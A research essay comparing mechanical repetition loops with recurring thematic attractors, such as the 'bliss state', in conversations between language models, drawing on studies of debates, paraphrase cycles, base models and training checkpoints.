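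Models from companies other than Anthropic can also reach the bliss state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of six models from six companies talk to each other for 60 messages, and several of the models reached that state. Only one of the six was a Claude model, so Anthropic's own training can't be the only cause of the pattern.

### End states in debates

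The debates that Ko and Geiping ran had assigned topics, yet each model still seemed to move toward its own end state. Their separation score, the ratio of squared distances described earlier, is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Let $W_A$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s end states from their center, $W_B$ the same for the nearest other model, and $D$ the distance between the two centers. The score then works out to

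$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A}.$$

The score can therefore never be below 1, and two models with the same distribution of end states would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2, so the scores alone don't establish that each model has its own end states. A score below 2 doesn't mean that the end states overlap, though, because the score also depends on how widely the other model's end states are spread.

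The repeated runs are more convincing. Ko and Geiping ran the debates with three random seeds for selected models, and the replies ended in comparable regions each time. They also had a language model rate the replies for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for comments on the conversation itself, while Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.12. Anthropic used a very different prompt and found that the conversation itself was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations. Since the habit appears both in debates about public policy and in conversations without a topic, it probably comes from the model's training.

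When two different models debated each other, their end states were on average 24 percent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Some of this may come from sharing a conversation, since two speakers who answer each other tend to discuss the same points. The end state was the reply at the last turn, usually the twentieth, so it is unknown whether the models would have stayed there in a longer debate.

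### What separates the two kinds

The table compares the two kinds of attractor, and it marks where evidence is missing.

| | Mechanical attractors | Thematic attractors |
|---|---|---|
| What recurs | Tokens or actions | Subjects, moods or styles |
| Entropy | Falls almost to zero in text loops | No measurements |
| Response to higher temperature | Fewer text loops, but sometimes more repeated tool calls | No direct test |
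| Dependence on training | Training changes how often they occur, but base models have them too | The theme varies with the model; no evidence from base models |
| Ease of escape | Hard once a loop is established | Varies; no test comparable to those for loops |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Bliss Attractor as Entropy Minimum*, predicts that token entropy falls steadily as a conversation approaches the bliss state, but does not measure it. Entropy probably is low once each message has shrunk to the same emoji, but by then the pattern is mechanical repetition.

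In research on sameness across answers, most answers to the same request remained similar even at a temperature of 2. This is the closest evidence on how temperature affects recurring themes, but each answer came from a separate conversation, so it doesn't show what a higher temperature would do to a long one.

Base models can fall into mechanical attractors without a trained assistant character. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two different base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B. Each model continued the other's latest text in passages of up to 50 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Of 50 conversations, each started from its own opening sentence, 35 fell into repetition within 25 turns. One of them began with a remark about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list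 of local places the writer likes. Some of the other 15 drifted far from their subject, sometimes jumping suddenly to code or lists of numbers. The researchers did not report a theme that recurred across conversations, but they weren't looking for one.

Speech models can loop in a similar way. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time. Their loops usually consisted of short, common words such as "of" and "yeah", and the dominant word became more frequent before the loop began. To test whether recent output causes this, the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up, into the model's context. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

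The best evidence that loops are hard to escape is that the teacher model nearly always continued its student's loop. Thematic patterns seem easier to avoid early on. When copies of Claude Opus 4 could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual content appeared. A new question can also interrupt a theme. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models survey questions and harmful requests after their conversations had finished, and the models responded to both. The conversations still shifted the survey answers, and conversations that had reached the bliss state led to the safest responses.

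Other themes persist despite instructions. In free conversation, copies of GPT-5.2 tend to design frameworks and procedures for each other. One conversation had a system prompt that banned frameworks, decision trees and similar structures. It began by discussing the feeling of being busy but not satisfied, but by turn 22 the models had produced a branching decision procedure. In three runs that combined the same ban with a concrete topic, rock climbing, the conversation stayed on climbing, although it became extremely technical. These are only a few conversations, but they suggest that a concrete topic may help more than a ban.

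### Paraphrases that alternate

Some patterns are hard to classify as either verbatim loops or recurring themes. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In a sentence about the filibuster, a way of delaying votes in the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

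To measure this alternation, the researchers compared each version $T_i$ with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{i=3}^{M} d(T_i, T_{i-2})$$

Here $M$ is the number of versions and $d$ is the edit distance, scaled so that 0 means identical texts. A perfect two-step cycle has a $\kappa$ of 1, but so does a text that never changes. The researchers therefore also compared all pairs of versions and found that even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones. For English sentences, $\kappa$ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

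The cycles persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered $\kappa$ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Raising the temperature made successive versions differ more, but they kept alternating until the output became nonsense.

However, the procedure limited the effect of randomness. By default, the model wrote ten candidates in each round and used the most probable one as the input for the next. When Wang and colleagues used a random candidate instead, the cycle became noticeably weaker. Choosing randomly among finished paraphrases therefore weakens the cycles more than raising the temperature does.

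These cycles are mechanical if judged by what recurs, because nearly the same words return every two rounds. But the model cannot be copying the version from two rounds ago, since it is given only the latest one. A better explanation is that models tend to produce a few phrasings and the task requires them to change whatever they receive, so changing "protection" back to "safeguard" satisfies the request. When the researchers also showed the model the version before the latest one, and required the new version to differ from both, the cycle grew from two steps to three.

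The researchers found the same alternation in other tasks that a model can reverse, including polishing a text ($\kappa$ = 0.86) and translating it back and forth (0.87). In the translation task, every second version is in the same language by design, so a faithful translator would also produce a high score.

### Empty thanks and self-reproach

The Allen Institute for AI releases versions of its open Olmo models saved during training, so researchers can track how conversations between two copies of a model change. At one point in the training on example answers, conversations from all five opening prompts fell into exact repetition, with the two copies exchanging the same polite thanks and offers of help until the 30 turns were over. Versions that had also gone through preference training wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations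 had shrunk to short meditative lines such as "Just being. Together."

Within one family of models, the output goes from mechanical repetition to varied text and then to something close to the bliss state. The released models had no single end state, so the meditative mood was only a tendency.

Compression ratios roughly confirm the difference in repetition. Three files of conversations from the stage with the exact loops had ratios between 23 and 40, compared with 17 for the released reasoning model and about 11 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are crude because they cover whole files, including formatting, and do not control for length. Files of conversations between two different models had ratios of 3 to 4, while nearly all the self-conversation files were above 9. This gap is so large that differences in how the files store text may explain part of it.

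Gemini's self-reproach in 2025 began as a recurring theme and ended in a verbatim loop. Its attempts to fix the bug also kept failing, so the early self-reproach may have been a response to repeated bad results from outside the model as much as to its own earlier comments.

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers had deliberately made fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge by strongly activating an internal feature for it. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked what it looked like, it described itself as the bridge.

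This fixation could appear in the first reply to an unrelated question, so it needed no feedback. It is better described as a constant push toward one subject than as an attractor that the text gradually approached. Researchers have also made models repeat themselves by strengthening repetition features. But strengthening a feature can promote almost any behavior, so the two failures may still have different causes when they occur naturally.

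### Are themes loops at a higher level?

It is tempting to see a recurring theme as a loop in which ideas take the place of words. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Both patterns develop when a model reads its own output, or output much like it.
2. Circling in meaning can come before a verbatim loop.
3. The two patterns therefore have the same cause.

In most of these cases the model is reading its own earlier output, but it also does this in every coherent essay it writes. Verbatim loops and recurring themes both require the model to read its own output, but this doesn't explain why the process sometimes fails.

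The writer Scott Alexander suggests a more specific process in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). Training gave Claude a friendly, open-minded character that leans slightly toward spiritual subjects. Each copy then responds to the other's lean, and the small bias accumulates. A simple model shows how this could work. Let $x_n$ be the share of spiritual content in turn $n$, $b$ the share that the model would add unprompted, and $r$ the fraction of the previous turn's share that it carries over:

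$$x_{n+1} = b + r\,x_n$$

With $b$ = 2 percent and $r$ = 0.9, the share grows from 2 percent in the first turn to 13 percent in the tenth and 19 percent in the thirtieth. It approaches $b/(1-r)$, or 20 percent. No theme develops if $b$ is zero, however strong the feedback, and the share stays at 2 percent if $r$ is zero.

In this model, the trained bias supplies the theme and the feedback amplifies it. Verbatim loops depend much less on such a bias, since even strings of random tokens become more probable with each copy. The model also allows a theme to level off before it takes over the text. This fits a result from Ko and Geiping, who had copies of a language model discuss each topic without assigned sides. Each model's stated opinion settled at a characteristic level rather than growing more extreme. However, opinions are only one aspect of a conversation, and nobody has measured $b$ or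 $r$ in real conversations.

The second premise is supported by the Gemini log and by the reasoning models that rephrased an idea several times before they began to repeat a sentence. But it holds only for some loops. According to *Circular Reasoning*, loops of digits have different triggers from loops of sentences. Many themes also never become loops. More than half of Mythos Preview's conversations remained coherent while returning repeatedly to the subject of their own ending.

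Even when one pattern precedes the other, the order doesn't show that they share a cause. A model that cannot solve a problem may keep rephrasing its ideas because it has no better ones. The rephrasings may then make certain words so probable that the model falls into a verbatim loop, which it sustains by copying its earlier text.

The main objection to the conclusion is that trained character plays a role in recurring themes. The Claude models returned to subjects typical of their generation, and Haiku 4.5 showed the same habit in two very different settings. If themes were simply loops made of ideas, they would probably depend on whatever came up early in the conversation, as verbatim loops often do. Paraphrase cycles also count against a single cause, because they bring back earlier wording that is no longer in the model's context.

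A defender of the claim could answer that feedback causes some theme to recur and character determines which one. In support, the end states of the Claude models changed from one generation to the next while repetition of some kind remained common, and the two base models fell into repetition without any assistant character. Yet these conversations also lacked a task and new outside information. People with nothing to do and nobody else to talk to might also keep returning to a few subjects, and that would not prove they were copying their earlier sentences.

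The claim would be stronger if researchers found one mechanism behind both patterns. Attention heads that copy whole words or concepts, which Feucht and colleagues distinguish from heads that copy single tokens, are a plausible candidate. If these heads sustain themes, disabling them during a self-conversation should weaken the theme more than disabling the token-level heads does, while disabling the token-level heads should weaken a verbatim loop more. A simpler test would be to replace a few turns of a conversation with neutral text. A theme that depends on feedback should then take several turns to return, while one that comes directly from the model's character should return immediately.
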